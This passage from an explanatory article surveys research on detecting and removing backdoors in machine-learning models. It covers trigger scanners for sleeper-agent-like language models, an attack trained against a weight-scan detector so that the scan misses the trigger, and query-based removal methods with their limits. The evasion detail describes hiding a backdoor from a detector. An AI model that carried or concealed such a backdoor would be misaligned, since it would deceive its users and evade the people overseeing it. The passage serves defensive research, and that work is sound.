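A failed search is much weaker evidence than a proof that no efficient test exists. When Hughes and colleagues looked for the planted triggers in ordinary backdoored models, a standard gradient-based search found none of them, but a method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals found 42 per cent. Another scanner, in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), recovers working triggers from models similar to the sleeper agents without being given the trigger or the target behaviour. It relies on the models' tendency to memorise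 their poisoned data and on unusual patterns in their attention and outputs.

Attackers can also adapt to new detectors. Khilar added the score from his own weight scan to the poisoning loss as a penalty. The scan then failed to identify the trigger, while attack success stayed at 100 per cent and clean accuracy did not change. But in all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights, so combining the same measurements differently might have found it. Training against a particular detector does not rule out a better one, whereas the cryptographic proofs do, at least for efficient testers.

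Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender knows which behaviour the attacker wants, which the theory doesn't require. They assume this because a language model has countless responses that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it answer in Spanish. A defender who didn't know which behaviour was malicious would find many such harmless triggers. Comparing the model with a clean one would rule out most of them, since the clean model would respond in the same way.

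### Removal without detection

A defender may be unable to detect a backdoor, so in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to remove one without finding it. They query the suspect model only on inputs that the attacker could not have anticipated.

A program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs illustrates the idea. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two answers. The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three answers are right. At most about 45 per cent of attempts contain an error. The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost always right, even if P gives the wrong answer when used to add x and y directly.

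A similar method works when the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. To check a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so an accurate model is probably right about both. Suppose the points are 8 and 10 units from x* in the same direction, and the model predicts 26 and 30. The prediction rises by 2 per unit, so the output at x* should be 26 − 8 × 2 = 10, whatever the backdoor makes the model output there. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

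However, small errors grow. If the two predictions were 26.1 and 29.9, the result at x* would be 10.9, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.9. In the basic method, this growth is proportional to the number of input features. A more complicated version reduces it somewhat, and its average result is exactly the correct linear function if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. The approach also works for polynomials, but errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

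For inputs made up of +1s and −1s, Goldwasser and colleagues can repair a whole model at once. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of the input values. Their method needs the correct labels to be close to a function, such as a shallow decision tree, in which every product that occurs has a weight of at least τ. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which products matter, then estimates their weights again from trusted data. An attacker cannot hide one of these products without making the model noticeably less accurate, and cannot influence the new weights. But the suspect model must already be very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0003 for τ = 0.1.

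Under the general guarantee, the defender fixes a distribution of accurate, clean models before seeing the suspect model. These could be the models that honest training produces. The removal method must then output models from nearly that distribution, whichever accurate model it receives. The repaired model is still compared with clean models and need not answer every input correctly. As Georgiev and colleagues also argued, the clean models need not come from the original training procedure. When the method repairs whole models, the guarantee covers every possible test, including one that uses the attacker's key, because the result hardly depends on which backdoored model the attacker supplied.

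These methods require knowing what kind of function gives the correct answers and how the inputs are distributed. The proofs assume the inputs are spread uniformly over a suitable region. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that when the labels have no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting a similar number of new labelled examples and training from scratch. Image recognition and written language have structure, but nobody has described it precisely enough to apply these guarantees.
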